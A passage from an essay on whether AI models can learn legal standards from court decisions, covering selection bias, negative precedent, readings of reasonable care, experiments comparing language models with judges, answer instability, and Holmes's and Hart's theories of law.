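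The strength of these effects is uncertain. According to Klerman and Lee, a large body of evidence confirms that tried cases differ from settled ones, but there is only modest support for Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials. Siegelman and Donohue (1995) found that job discrimination suits filed during recessions settled more often and succeeded less often than others, which suggests that weak claims tend to drop out before judgment. However, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) reports that settlements and court awards in New York were remarkably similar in size, though it adds that models with selection effects can also explain this.

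Even the direction of the bias depends on what the parties know. Lee and Klerman (2016) explain in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that if only one side has private information, the theory predicts that extreme cases are more likely to reach trial. Klerman, Lee and Liu found in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* that when both sides have private information, close cases are usually more likely to do so. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with a standard correction to the data. The developer would need to know about the disputes that settled, and settlements are often confidential.

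### What rejected claims teach

Courts define a standard by deciding both what violates it and what does not. When a judge rejects a claim, the decision sets a limit that later courts have to respect. Researchers call this negative precedent, and they call a decision in the claimant's favour positive precedent. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) describes negative precedent as contracting the scope of the law.

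*On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022) tested whether models learn from both the claims a court accepts and the claims it rejects. It used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Earlier researchers had usually trained models to predict, for each article, whether the court found a violation. In that data, a "no" can mean that the court rejected the claim or that nobody made it. The paper separated the two by extracting the full list of claims from each judgment. Its main dataset covered 14 articles, with 8,372 cases for training and 1,034 for testing.

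The models were scored on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the true instances and raises few false alarms. The best simple model scored 75.06 at predicting violations. No simple model scored above 10.09 at predicting rejected claims, while random guessing scored 11.12.

A shortage of examples does not seem to explain the models' weaker results on rejected claims. For two of the articles, the training data contained more rejected claims than violations, but the models still did much worse on the rejected claims. For one of these articles, the right to an effective remedy, two of the four kinds of model in the study identified no rejected claims correctly.

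Valvoda and colleagues suspect that the cause is how judges reject claims. A judge can often uphold a claim by saying that the new case is like an old one, but to reject a claim, the judge usually has to distinguish the old case by finding the particular fact that makes the new one different. Violations of an article may therefore resemble one another, while rejected claims may have little in common because each differed from some precedent in its own way. The court's yearly reports support this conjecture, since they show that a claim almost always fails when the judges distinguish an earlier case.

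The best simple models got *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* wrong. Religious parents caned their children, the German authorities placed the children in foster care, and the parents complained that this violated their right to family life. On the surface, the case looks more like the earlier *Shuruk v. Switzerland*, which also involved religion, alleged abuse and a state's intervention in a family, and in which the court found a violation. A lawyer would notice that the state in *Wetjen* was protecting children from harm, as it was in the earlier *Suss v. Germany*, where the authorities had stopped a divorced father from seeing his daughter because the parents quarrelled during visits. The court found no violation in either case.

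A model with a different structure got it right. It first estimated the chance that a lawyer would claim a violation of the article, and then the chance that such a claim would succeed:

P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation if claimed))

If there is a 90 per cent chance of a claim and a 40 per cent chance that the claim would succeed, the chance of a rejected claim is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. Calculating the chance this way raised the best score on rejected claims to 24.01, still less than a third of the score on violations. The improved model scored higher only because claims are easy to predict. Valvoda and colleagues say it had not learned anything more about the law.

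These models were small compared with later ones, and many read only the first few hundred words of each case. Current language models can handle whole judgments and may do much better. The result is still a useful warning about how to test them. A developer who measured only the 75 would have thought the model had learned the standard, when it had mostly learned what violations look like. An AI system with that gap would probably be too cautious, because it would recognise conduct that resembles a past violation but miss the fact that makes it lawful.

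### Reasons, stated and unstated

An obvious remedy is to train models on judges' written reasons as well as the outcomes. Goldberg's opinion explains why an adviser's honest belief is no defence, an explanation that six examples of scalping would not provide. The fiduciary experiment lost much of this reasoning when it removed the discussion of other cases, but training on complete opinions would keep it.

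But it is difficult to tell whether the model then uses the reasons. McBride argues that neither a correct answer nor a step-by-step explanation proves that a system reached a result by reasoning, since it may be reproducing patterns in its training text. McBride wrote this soon after the release of GPT-4, and the general claim that such systems do not reason is harder to defend for the models of 2026, but the narrower point about evidence still holds. A developer who wants to know whether a model follows Goldberg's reasoning has to test it on cases where the reasoning and the surface pattern give different answers, such as the case of the adviser whose secret trade loses money.

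The stated reasons may also be incomplete. Legal realists hold that judges' decisions also reflect policy, morality and the judges' own sense of justice, which an opinion does not have to mention. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) describes a study in which people rated the voices of male lawyers in the US Supreme Court from recordings less than three seconds long. The lawyers who sounded less masculine were more likely to win. This is only a correlation, and something else that varied with the voices may have affected the outcomes. But a model trained to predict outcomes would use such a signal if it were in the data, even though no lawyer thinks a man's voice is part of the law.

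In US negligence cases, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless, and it normally returns its verdict without giving reasons.

### Old injustices as right answers

In training data, a court's decision is the right answer by definition. An unjust decision gets the same kind of label as a just one, so the model cannot distinguish them.

If past decisions were unjust, testing a model on held-out cases rewards it for copying the injustice. Suppose 100 people from a disfavoured group brought valid claims and courts wrongly rejected 20 of them. A model that upholds every valid claim will match the record in 80 cases, while one that has learned to reject the same 20 will match it in all 100. Deleting any mention of the group from the data may not prevent this, since an address or occupation can reveal who belongs to it.

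The selection of disputes can also hide the problem. If everyone knows that courts will reject a certain kind of claim, then by Priest and Klein's reasoning such claims will rarely reach judgment, and many of the people affected will not sue. A developer who searches the judgments for signs of bias could therefore miss the most predictable injustices, because they may appear least often in the data.

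A developer could remove decisions that now look unjust, or give them less weight. That may well be right, but the model would then learn from the developer's view of which decisions were correct. Nay's main reason for using law was to avoid relying on developers' own ethics.

### Five readings of reasonable care

So far the developer has known which standard to teach, but with "reasonable care" this is unclear. In an English case of 1856, reproduced in CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence*, Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what "a reasonable man" would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not. American courts still use a version of this definition, which Sheppard calls the reasonably prudent person test. Scholars disagree about what the test means. Sheppard compares five readings and ranks them by how easily a developer could get the data, how reliable the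 resulting program would be, and how well it would fit existing law.

| Reading | What the program has to work out | Data | Reliability | Legal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conduct | Whether the defendant took less care than people usually do | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Learned Hand formula | Whether the precaution cost less than the harm it would have been expected to prevent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Convention | Whether the defendant broke a shared expectation of the community | 4 | 4 | 1 |
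| Moral approaches | Whether the defendant acted wrongly | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Deflationary | What a jury would have decided | 1 | 1 (very uncertain) | 5 |

A rank of 1 is best. The two readings with the most accessible data are the two that fit the law worst.

The formula takes its name from Learned Hand, the judge who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

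B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. A program can apply this instantly once it has the three numbers.

A developer can train a program on different readings of the negligence standard. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* describes a railway whose coal-powered trains have a 50 per cent chance each year of starting a fire that does $200,000 of damage to crops, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Electrifying the tracks would prevent every fire. Suppose that this would cost $60,000 a year and that most railways have not done it. A program that applies the Hand formula would find the railway negligent, because electrification costs less than the expected loss, while one that applies the average-conduct reading would not, because the railway took as much care as other railways.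 Both programs would be working correctly on the same facts, so the farmers' claim would succeed or fail depending on which reading the developer chose.

The formula can also build inequality into the standard. If the crops beside another stretch of track belong to poorer farmers and are worth half as much, the expected loss there is $50,000 and the formula does not require the railway to protect them. Sheppard makes a similar point about injuries to people. A poorer victim usually receives less compensation, so the formula requires less care towards that person.

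Courts do not generally tell juries to use the Hand formula, though Sheppard names Louisiana as the exception among the states. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and says it almost never explains courts' decisions. Ordinary people do not seem to apply it either. In experiments by Christopher Jaeger that Sheppard reports, participants found a defendant negligent 66.5 per cent of the time when the missing precaution was worth its cost and 63.3 per cent when it was not. Information about other people's behaviour mattered far more. Participants found negligence 77.3 per cent of the time when told that 90 per cent of people would have avoided the accident, and 50.5 per cent when told that only 10 per cent would have.

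The average-conduct reading is simple to program where data exist. Modern cars record speed and braking in great detail, so a developer could calculate how drivers usually behave on a wet road. Other activities leave almost no record. Sheppard mentions a Michigan case about a child whose lawnmower allegedly threw debris at someone. The court noted that the child had inspected the grass first, but nobody collects statistics on such inspections. The legal objection is more serious, because what people usually do may be careless. No state's model jury instructions refer to average conduct.

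The convention reading fits those instructions best. Its test is whether most people in the relevant community take the precaution and expect others to take it. To apply that test, a program would have to find out what people criticise one another for, which Sheppard thought in 2021 was a long way off. Leading programs for detecting attitudes in text had recently failed 70 to 80 per cent of the time when researchers changed the meaning of sentences in film reviews. Language models have since become much better at this, so the reading is probably easier to build than its rank suggests. A program trained on it would still learn a community's prejudices along with its safety habits. Moral approaches could exclude those prejudices, but their supporters do not agree on a method that a developer could implement.

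Sheppard expected that people in a hurry to automate the test would favour the Hand formula, and to a lesser extent average conduct, because the technology for these was closer to ready. A developer who trains a model to match what courts and juries decided, and judges it by how often it does so, may not notice that they are choosing a reading of the test. But this approach comes very close to the deflationary reading, which Sheppard ranks last for legal fit because it gives no special place to what the law says.

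This may be tolerable for an AI system that only guides its own conduct, since a good forecast of what a court would decide helps it avoid legal trouble. If the same system decided the farmers' claim against the railway, the developer's choice of interpretation would determine who paid for the crops.

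## How well models apply standards to new facts

Past judgments are a poor test of whether a model can apply a standard to a new dispute. The model may have read them in training, and nobody can change one fact in a decided case to see whether the result changes. An invented case avoids both problems. The law professor Eric Posner and the independent researcher Shivam Saran gave language models two cases that other scholars had prepared for experiments on human judges.

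### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges. Beatrice Parker is badly injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law would cap it at $250,000 (the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019). The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

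Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treats this as the state where both parties lived at the time, though Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allows only one answer.
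- **The place.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- **Sympathy.** Either Parker or Rodgers came across as the more deserving person, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs. None of this has any bearing on which law applies.

Three factors with two options each produced eight versions. Each judge received one version and had 50 minutes to read the findings of fact, both sides' arguments, and the cases and statutes they cited. Posner and Saran gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5 25 times for each version, for a total of 200 runs.

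| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Correct law under the design | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

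GPT-5 followed the law, as the study defined it, in 100 per cent of its runs. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The 52 per cent figure is a little unfair to the judges. Of the 61 judges, 48 drew the South Dakota standard, which they found harder. If all eight versions count equally, as they did for GPT-5, the judges' figure rises to 61 per cent. They also worked under time pressure, without the clerks and colleagues who would help them in a real case.

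GPT-5 made no mistakes in 200 runs, but Posner and Saran accept that this is more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges. If the runs are independent, GPT-5's error rate on these case materials is unlikely to be above about 1.5 per cent. That is a strong result, but it covers only eight versions of one accident and does not show how GPT-5 would do on a different dispute. To check whether GPT-5 might have seen the experiment in training, Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from. It could not identify the source, and several times it wrongly credited the law professor Cass Sunstein.

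### The judges and the cap

Kansas law was the correct answer for 28 of the 61 judges (46 per cent), but only 19 of the 61 (31 per cent) applied it. Most of the shortfall arose under the South Dakota standard. When the standard called for the cap, 17 of 23 judges departed from it, compared with 9 of 25 when it called for full damages.

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges disliked the cap itself. The case papers describe Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and a judge might think it unjust to leave anyone so badly hurt with a third of her damages, whether or not she is likeable. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. A standard gives a judge more room than a rule to act on such a view. The judges applied the cap less often than the law required, by 8 percentage points under the rule and by 17 under the standard. The two judges who avoided the cap under Wyoming's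 rule needed an exception to do so, and both relied on the one for public policy.

The evidence for this is thin, because the samples are small and the differences in how often judges applied the cap are not statistically significant. Confusion also accounts for some of the departures. Rodgers moved to another state after the accident, and 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the South Dakota standard wrote that the parties lived in different states, although only where they lived at the time of the accident matters. But confusion should have been equally common whichever party it favored, and 9 of 23 judges made this mistake when it helped them avoid the cap, compared with 5 of 25 when it led them to apply it.

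Klerman and Spamann acknowledged a more basic flaw in the experiment. The two courts' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming has a rule that favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that favours the parties' shared home. Judges who believed that the place of the accident should count would seem to follow the law in Wyoming and depart from it in South Dakota, even if they treated rules and standards alike. To separate the effects of form and content, an experimenter would also need a court with a rule that favours the shared home and another with a standard that favours the place of the accident.

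### A perfect score that meant nothing

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law | Rule or standard followed more often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | no difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% | no difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% | rule |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 90% | rule |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% | no clear difference |
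| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% | rule |
| Judges | 52% | rule (77% against 46%) |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% | no clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | standard (100% against 0%) |

GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time but never followed the Wyoming rule, probably because it chose the law of the parties' shared home regardless of what the court's law required. A developer who tested it only on the standard would have given it a perfect score, the same as GPT-5's, even though it probably wasn't applying the standard. The experiment revealed the failure because it also included a court where the same facts required the opposite answer.

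The sympathy test has a similar weakness when used alone. A program that always answered "Nebraska" would pass, because it would give the same answer whether the case involved a drug dealer or a paramedic. A good test should therefore also change the relevant facts and check whether the model responds.

GPT-4o's mistakes were surprisingly similar to the judges'. All 21 occurred where the standard called for the cap, and 12 involved the same misunderstanding about where the parties lived. But 7 of GPT-4o's wrong opinions also mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap, while none of the 17 judges who went wrong in the same situation did. If the cap did influence those judges, a model could not have learned that from their written opinions.

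### A war crimes appeal

The second case was much further from ordinary work. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal adapted from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Lars Klöhn had written the adaptation and put it to 31 US federal judges. A senior officer had supplied an army that went on to commit atrocities. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

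Each judge received a precedent under which the conviction should be either upheld or overturned, with half the judges receiving each kind. The defendant was either a man who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times.

GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent but showed no clear change with the defendant's character, while the judges' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The model and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. In that situation, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment upheld it about 91 per cent of the time.

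Lawyers call this way of deciding formalism, which means applying the stated law alone, whatever the result. Posner and Saran think the resemblance to students counts against GPT-4o, since otherwise students would have to be better judges than the professionals. But students may have been the better judges in this experiment, because its designers chose a fact they considered legally irrelevant, and experience on the bench seems to have made people more responsive to it. On the other hand, the precedent was only persuasive, so judges were free to reject it, and they might reasonably see remorse as a clue to the defendant's intent. The experiment shows that the two groups decided differently, but it can't establish which decided the appeal correctly.

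Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. Sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, and the effect of precedent disappeared. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction but added some policy arguments for the precedent. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted in every version that 17 or 18 would favour conviction. But when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy mattered about as much as it had for the judges. An irrelevant fact may therefore affect a model's decisions under one set of instructions but not another, so a developer has to test the model and its instructions together.

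A model can also show a sympathy effect in one case but not in another. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 showed none in the car accident case but did in the war crimes appeal, though GPT-4.1 did so at only one of its two randomness settings. Gemini 3 Pro showed none in either case. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because they had to summarise the longest documents to fit its limited capacity. But by their account, those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

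### The same question, asked twenty times

These experiments involved disputes where the designers had an answer in mind. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) covers disputes chosen to be harder. The researchers took 500 federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one, and had OpenAI's o1 model condense each into five paragraphs, with the names changed and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three leading models of the time who should win, repeating each question 20 times in the same words. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

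| Model | Questions on which the answer changed at least once | Agreement with the actual court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, at the higher temperature it required, and its answer changed on 14 of them, or 28 per cent. Nobody outside the companies can be sure why a model at temperature zero gives different answers to the same question, but small differences in how separate servers round their calculations may change the answer when the decision is close.

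The percentages sound worse than they are, because a single stray answer in 20 counts as a change. Suppose that a model gives the less common answer with probability p. The chance that 20 answers will not all agree is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>20</sup> − p<sup>20</sup>

If a model gives the minority answer with probability p = 5 per cent on each run, the chance that 20 runs include at least one minority answer is about 64 per cent. Two users who asked it the same question would get conflicting answers 2p(1 − p) of the time, or 9.5 per cent. Models also sometimes split 14 to 6 over 20 runs, and at that rate two users would get conflicting answers 42 per cent of the time.

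A lawyer who compared conflicting answers from the same model found nothing unsound in any of them. The answers differed because the model had weighed the arguments differently. In one commercial speech dispute, which had also divided human judges, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary. The models answered yes on some runs and no on others.

A model can give the same answer every time even where the law is unsettled. All 500 questions had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times out of 20 on 447 of them. The models also mostly wavered on different questions, and all three changed their answers on only 24. A steady answer is therefore not evidence that the law is clear, though a developer can still treat a changed answer as a reason to stop and ask a person.

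### The same question in different words

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, was considering whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked ChatGPT and other chatbots, and suggested in a separate opinion that such models, which are trained on far more ordinary English than any judge has read, might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words.

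Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, report that Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Judge Newsom's question of whether the work was landscaping 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be if certain conditions held. Waldon and colleagues then ran their own demonstration with "landscaping" and "physically restrained", a phrase from another of Newsom's cases. They fixed the random settings so that others could reproduce the answers, and found that very subtle changes in wording could still lead to opposite results. They used one small model, Ministral-8B, and took only one answer to each prompt. They say that larger models may be less sensitive to such changes.

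Larger tests gave similar results. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi took five questions that supporters of the method had used and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers varied considerably with the phrasing, across several models and several ways of extracting an answer. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) re-examines the supporters' experiments and concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

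Purushothama and colleagues tested models on a wider range of disputes. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, wording the question nine different ways for each. About 30 people had already judged each scenario. The wordings included whether the policyholder was covered, whether the policyholder was *not* covered, and whether the model agreed that there was cover. GPT-4, the strongest model, reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but it did so under at least eight in 68. Three of the weaker models gave the same answer to every scenario when given the simplest wording.

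Some of the wordings would confuse many people too, such as asking whether they disagree that someone is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. At its best, and with some help from the researchers in interpreting its scores, GPT-4 matched the majority of people in 83 per cent of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched them in 61 per cent.

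In one scenario that GPT-4 got badly wrong, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers "Escape of Water" from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people did.

### Which of these results have dated

The models that changed their answers most in these tests are obsolete, so their percentages don't describe current models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also did better in the car accident case than GPT-4o and its contemporaries, whose results were mixed. GPT-5 reached the same result in all 25 runs of each version, even at a temperature of 1, where some variation is normal. It still made no mistakes when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment.

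This partly answers the work on instability, but the car accident was an easier test. It involved one rewording, compared with Choi's 2,000 paraphrases, and it had an intended answer, while the 500 appeals had divided experienced judges. A model can be consistent on questions with an intended answer and inconsistent on those that divide judges. GPT-5 already has successors, and repeating Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test on a current model would be fairly simple because they have published their questions and code.

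### How consistent are judges?

Instability in a model matters less if judges are just as unpredictable. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026). In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, with no upfront payment, or set an amount the defendant had to cover before release.

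Manchanda and colleagues tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and pending charges. Using at most five questions per decision, the trees matched between 75 and 100 per cent of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers conclude that the magistrates mostly behave like simple algorithms.

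That conclusion depends heavily on which cases they counted. Before measuring the trees' accuracy, they removed every decision that none of the good trees for that magistrate could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. If a tree is right about 90 per cent of the remaining decisions and wrong about all the removed ones, it is right about 74 per cent of the total. A program that refused every personal bond would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time, because the magistrates seldom granted one. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of how well the trees predict decisions, though some trees also did well on a fairer measure that gives equal weight to releases and refusals.

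Manchanda and colleagues defend removing these cases by arguing that they were noise. They read the records of 100 and found mistakes on forms, criminal histories from other counties, and details that the magistrate had heard but the database did not contain. The first two are clearly noise, but the third is harder to dismiss. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, and the magistrate released only one because the other's attack was more severe. Standards exist mainly to take account of such differences, so the researchers removed some of the decisions in which magistrates were most clearly applying a standard.

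The comparison between magistrates is more useful. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier case 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from facts missing from the data, but it still suggests that a defendant's freedom depended a good deal on which magistrate was on duty. Using a single model for everyone would at least remove that variation.

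A single model would also replace 21 approaches with one. Decision trees that imitated two of the magistrates gave different results in 305 of 326 cases involving defendants aged 24 or under who were accused of assaulting a relative and had at most one earlier warrant. A model trained on both magistrates' decisions would have to follow one of them or apply a compromise that neither had used. Its results would be consistent in either case, but somebody would have chosen a bail policy for young defendants without saying so.

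### When there is no answer to check against

Bail predictions can at least be checked against what happens later. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a released defendant either turns up in court or does not, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is very hard to measure. Posner and Saran discuss research on New York in which a model that predicted which defendants would fail to appear could have cut jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. After a judge decides whether an adviser's silence was a fraud, no later event shows whether the decision was right.

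Researchers usually judge a model's answer by what a court decided. Where the law is unsettled, this can penalise a model for reaching an answer that courts adopt only later. A model that read "fraud" broadly enough to cover scalping would have been marked wrong in 1962. The scores in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's table are hard to interpret for the same reason. A model that agrees with the majority 53 per cent of the time may be guessing, but its disagreements are not necessarily errors, because a federal judge had agreed with the other side in every one of those appeals.

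A developer can still test much of a model's behavior without knowing the right answer. In a case about an investment adviser's duty, the model's answer should stay the same if the developer rephrases the facts or makes the client more likeable, but it should change if the adviser tells the client about the secret shareholding. GPT-4.1 would have failed a test like this, and GPT-5 passed one. But if the adviser bought the shares eight months before recommending them and had honestly forgotten, the developer can check that the model gives the same answer every time but has no answer key for checking whether it is correct.

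An AI system that manages only its own conduct can disclose the shareholding, but one that decides the client's lawsuit has to pick a winner. Even if a model picked the same winner 20 times out of 20, the loser would have no better reason to think that the law was against them.

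## Whether predicting decisions settles what the law means

Under one old theory of law, a reliable forecast of what a court will do is the same thing as the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, presented this theory in an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*. He said that by "law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. He advised lawyers to look at the law as a bad man does, someone who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to avoid prison and damages. Seen this way, a duty to keep a contract is only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

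Nay places the proposal for learned standards in the tradition of Holmes and later "predictive" theories. This helps explain Nay's claim that standards used by an AI need no adjudication for "resolution of meaning". If the meaning of "fraud" is just a forecast of what courts will call fraud, a model that forecasts well captures the whole meaning of the word.

### Hart's objections

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart attacked the predictive theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). One of his objections is that a judge deciding a case is not predicting their own decision. When Justice Goldberg was deciding what "fraud or deceit" meant in 1963, a forecast of his own vote would not have helped him, because the vote depended on the reasons he was still weighing. Judges also use the law to justify their decisions to the losing party, and the fact that a decision was likely does not justify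 it. Lower-court judges do sometimes forecast what a higher court would decide, as federal judges do when a state's law is unclear, but the highest court has no court above it to forecast.

Hart also separated a final decision from a correct one by comparing a court to the scorer in a game. Players can keep score without an official by applying the scoring rule themselves. Once the game has an official scorer, the scorer's rulings stand even when they are mistaken, but the rule stays the same and the scorer's job is to apply it. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players of that game could only predict the scorer's rulings, and it would make no sense to call a ruling wrong.

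Litigants often complain that courts got the law wrong. When the SEC took the advisers' case to the Supreme Court, it argued that the Second Circuit had misread the statute, not that it could better predict how the Second Circuit would rule.

A model trained to predict judges' decisions can do best by learning a rule that no judge would put in an opinion. In the car accident experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, most judges under the South Dakota standard chose Nebraska law, which has no cap on damages, wherever the friends lived. The best forecast is therefore always "Nebraska", which matches 33 of the 48 judges, while applying the law of the friends' shared home matches only 22, though these samples are small.

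### Forecasting one's own case

The best reply to Hart is that he was describing judges, while Holmes was describing people who consult lawyers. An AI system deciding whether to disclose a shareholding is in the same position as Holmes's private citizen, because it is not ruling on a case. A citizen who wants to know in advance what a vague law requires can get only a forecast, and nobody thinks that asking a lawyer for one is a defective way of obeying the law.

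This reply mostly succeeds for the narrow claim. But it matters what the system forecasts. Suppose a court that heard about a hidden shareholding would call it fraud with probability 90 per cent, while only 2 per cent of such trades ever reach a court. Holmes's bad man cares about the chance of actually being held liable:

0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent

A system that acted on the 1.8 per cent would often keep quiet, while one that acted on the 90 per cent would disclose, which is plainly what Nay wants. Nay argues that an AI guided by contracts would have the advantage of not stopping midway to calculate whether breaking the agreement pays better than keeping it, and cites Holmes's remark about paying damages in a footnote. Nay therefore wants an AI to predict court decisions, as Holmes's bad man does, but not out of the bad man's self-interest.

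Hart asked why legal theory should concentrate on the bad man and ignore the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody will tell him what that is. The puzzled man also uses forecasts, but as evidence of the correct answer. If a forecast is 60 to 40, he still does not know what the law requires. He can disclose the shareholding to be safe, and so can an AI. That is sensible, but it does not settle what the standard means, so Nay's phrase "resolution of meaning" is too strong.

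### Open texture

Hart also thought such questions keep arising because general words are uncertain at the edges, which he called their open texture. If a sign at a park gate bans vehicles, nobody needs a court to decide that a family car is a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is a harder case. He thought every rule written in ordinary language has this uncertainty.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart on the two handicaps of anyone who tries to regulate the future: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Whoever wrote the park rule did not picture the toy car, so they never decided how much of the children's fun to give up for quiet. Studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not uncover a decision that nobody made. A judge who gets the case has to make what Hart calls "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

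If a model was trained on few cases about scooters, its predictions may be uncertain even on a question that courts settled long ago. More data of the same kind will resolve that uncertainty, but not uncertainty that comes from open texture.

Past decisions have open texture too. In another of Hart's examples, a father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy has to work out which details matter, such as whether he must use his right hand and whether he may put the hat back on once he sits down. A model that learns a standard from decided cases has the same problem, and two decisions of the South Dakota Supreme Court show how much past decisions can leave open.

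### A bus, a letter and a crash

In May 1989 Charlotte Chambers and 34 other South Dakotans chartered a bus from a South Dakota company to travel to a Tae Kwon Do tournament in Arkansas. At a stop in Missouri, Chambers fell on the steps of the bus and broke an ankle. She blamed a piece of candy dropped after the driver had handed out sweets to the children on the first leg of the trip. The company argued that she had been careless. Missouri law would allow a passenger who was 40 per cent to blame to recover 60 per cent of her losses, but South Dakota law would give her nothing, because it barred recovery by anyone whose fault was more than slight compared with the defendant's.

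Until 1992, South Dakota courts applied the law of the place where the injury happened, as Wyoming courts still did. That year, in *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter, Inc*, the South Dakota Supreme Court replaced that rule with the "most significant relationship" standard. Under this standard, courts consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred. They weigh these contacts by importance instead of counting them. The court chose South Dakota law and called it "merely fortuitous" that Chambers had slipped in Missouri.

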